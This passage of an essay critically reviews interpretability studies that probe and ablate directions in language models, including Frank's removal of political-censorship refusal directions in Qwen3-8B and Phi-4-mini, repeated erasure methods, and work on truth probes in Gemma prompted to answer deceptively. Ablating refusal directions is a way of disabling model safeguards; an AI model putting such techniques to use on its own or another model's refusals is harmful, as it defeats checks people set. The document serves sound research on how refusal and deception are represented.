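In Phi-4-mini, an unrelated direction added four refusals, more than there were to remove. The figures for unrelated directions are each the largest of 18 attempts, so they overstate the typical effect. Even so, two or three refusals are too few to show that the political direction is special.

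Qwen3-8B refuses often enough for a real test, but the result depends on which direction Frank removed. Removing a direction computed from Tiananmen prompts alone took refusal from about 100 percent to zero, presumably on Tiananmen prompts, since the rate over all 72 prompts was 24 percent before ablation. Removing a direction computed from all eight topics in his second set lowered the number of refusals on the 72 prompts only from 17 to 13 or 14. Frank explains that the broader direction dilutes the effect on each topic. He may be right, but the direction closest to a general concept still had little effect on refusal. A high held-out score for a probe trained on several topics, even combined with a successful ablation of a Tiananmen direction, is therefore not evidence that the model uses the general concept.

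The Tiananmen result had another flaw. Four of the eight prompts that Frank used to measure the effect had also helped him choose the strength of the ablation. He repeated the experiment with separate prompts and considers the problem solved. But even before ablation, the model refused neither of the two new Tiananmen prompts and none of the eight prompts on other topics, so the replication could not show that ablation removes refusals. In two of the six settings, the ablated model refused one of the eight prompts on other topics, which it had answered before.

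With the political direction removed, Qwen3-8B wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and about Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period of permitted criticism in 1950s China. Frank reports wrong events or dates in 72 percent of 96 responses, but his table lists 37 wrong events and 19 wrong dates, which is 56 responses, or 58 percent. Adding the 13 responses that lost the topic and offered generic filler brings the total to 69, or 72 percent. Another 18 were garbled, and one was accurate.

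He concludes that Qwen3-8B's architecture ties factual knowledge to censorship, whereas the other models keep the two separate. The choice of prompts could also explain the result. A direction that separates Tiananmen prompts from controls probably includes much of what identifies Tiananmen, so removing it might well leave the model unable to identify the event. Removing the harmful-request direction from Qwen3-8B did not make it name a wrong event in any of 48 responses, but that direction came from prompts on other subjects. A better comparison would be to remove a direction computed from prompts about an uncensored event, such as the Kent State shootings, and check whether the model starts confusing that event with others.

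### Does removing one direction test necessity?

Even a clean ablation removes only one way of reading the concept. Jiang objects that researchers treat a large drop in performance as proof that the model needed the information, and no drop as proof that it didn't, without checking that the information is gone. Researchers can check this by fitting a new probe on the ablated states. In the two-number example, the new probe reads the second number and is still perfectly accurate.

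Jiang found the same in small trained models that track parity (whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones so far), combine permutations or count open brackets. After Jiang removed a single direction, 58 of 60 new probes scored within 0.02 of the original. To remove more of the information, Jiang fitted a probe, removed its direction, fitted another, and continued until no linear probe beat chance or the number of removed directions reached a limit. Jiang then compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues had used this kind of repeated erasure in 2021, calling it amnesic probing, to test whether models rely on linguistic properties.

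For parity and permutations, removing one direction reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9 percent. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random sets reduced it by at most 3.9 percent. The models had depended heavily on information that seemed unimportant when only one direction was removed. In the one clear exception, a parity model, erasure left the new probe at 51.4 percent accuracy but did not harm the model's own answers.

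Erasure has limits as well. On the bracket task, it removed the maximum of 100 directions out of 128, and removing 100 random directions was also very damaging. In larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before hitting the limit on removed directions. A model could also keep the information in a form that no linear probe can read.

Some positive results survive Jiang's objection. If removing a direction stops refusals and removing comparable directions doesn't, the refusals depended on that direction, which is all that Frank claims at the third level. The objection weakens null results more. Frank tested one model on 8 prompts with gender stereotypes and 8 neutral ones, found that removing the resulting direction changed nothing, and suggested that the model detects stereotypes without acting on them. A second copy of the information or the tiny sample would explain the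 result equally well.

Applying the refitting check to Frank's 48 prompts requires scoring the new probe on held-out topics, because with 4,095 dimensions left, training accuracy would stay at 100 percent whether or not the concept was gone.

Repeated erasure fails in a different way with so few prompts. Each ridge probe's weights are a weighted sum of the centred training states, and 48 such states span at most 47 dimensions. After at most 47 removals, all the training states are identical and no probe can separate them. But the states of new prompts can still contain the concept in directions along which the original 48 never varied, so erasure can appear complete when it isn't.

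### Directions that detect and directions that control

The direction a probe finds may also work poorly for changing behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. A probe distinguished the two groups with a cross-validated AUROC of 1.000. But when the researchers steered the model with the difference between its average states for the two groups, it refused less often and made up more answers.

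To get a direction that does produce refusals, they used the model's output weights, which contain a vector for each word that, when added to the model's state, makes that word more likely. They averaged the vectors for openers such as "No" and "cannot" and subtracted the average for words such as "Yes" and "The". This refusal direction had a cosine of −0.06 with the difference between the average states. Its cosine with a second detecting direction, built from openers such as "Unfortunately", was 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees).

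Galeone and colleagues treat the second figure as a stable property of language models, because it was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and the same before and after instruction tuning. Their word lists offer a simpler explanation. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" is added in one and subtracted in the other. If all word vectors had the same length and were at right angles, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

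0.05 / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

The title's phrase "failed control" is also too strong for this second direction, because steering with it reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent.

For output format, one direction both detected and controlled the behaviour. Gemma always put code fences (marks that set off a block of code) around its JSON data. A direction built from the output weights identified fenced responses and, when added, removed the fences every time. None of 100 random directions did this. But a second direction, computed from the hidden states of fenced and unfenced responses, was nearly at right angles to the first. Galeone and colleagues therefore conclude that the angle between a detecting and a controlling direction can't be used to predict whether steering will work. Their refusal direction controls behaviour but had an AUROC of only about 0.7 as a detector, so a direction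 can pass Frank's third level while doing poorly as a probe.

A truth probe can separate its classes perfectly and still be useless for steering, at least when the steering is weak. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested one on a model that never answered a "rival" truthfully. Steering at strengths up to 8.6 percent of the typical length of a hidden state produced no truthful answers in 1,000 attempts at each strength, which puts the underlying rate of truthful answers below about 0.3 percent. Stronger steering might still work.

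In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of learned features. They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with a truth probe, then by how strongly each affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also found little overlap between the features that contribute to a probe's score and those that drive the text the model generates, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

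Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the model's answer. This changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. Part of the gap between shared and probe-only features is expected, because the researchers chose the shared ones partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half the data and measured the effect on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 percent for shared features against 8.5 percent for probe-only ones. Probe-only features still changed far more answers than random ones, so they weren't irrelevant to the model.

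Frank's follow-up reports that in three models, an intermediate-layer attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) starts the process that leads to refusal, and later heads strengthen the signal.

Tiwari and colleagues also checked which way the answers changed, which is the kind of evidence Frank's fourth level requires. On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy under the instruction to deceive did not rise above its original 40 percent, so the intervention had made the model more inclined to answer "False" without making it more honest.
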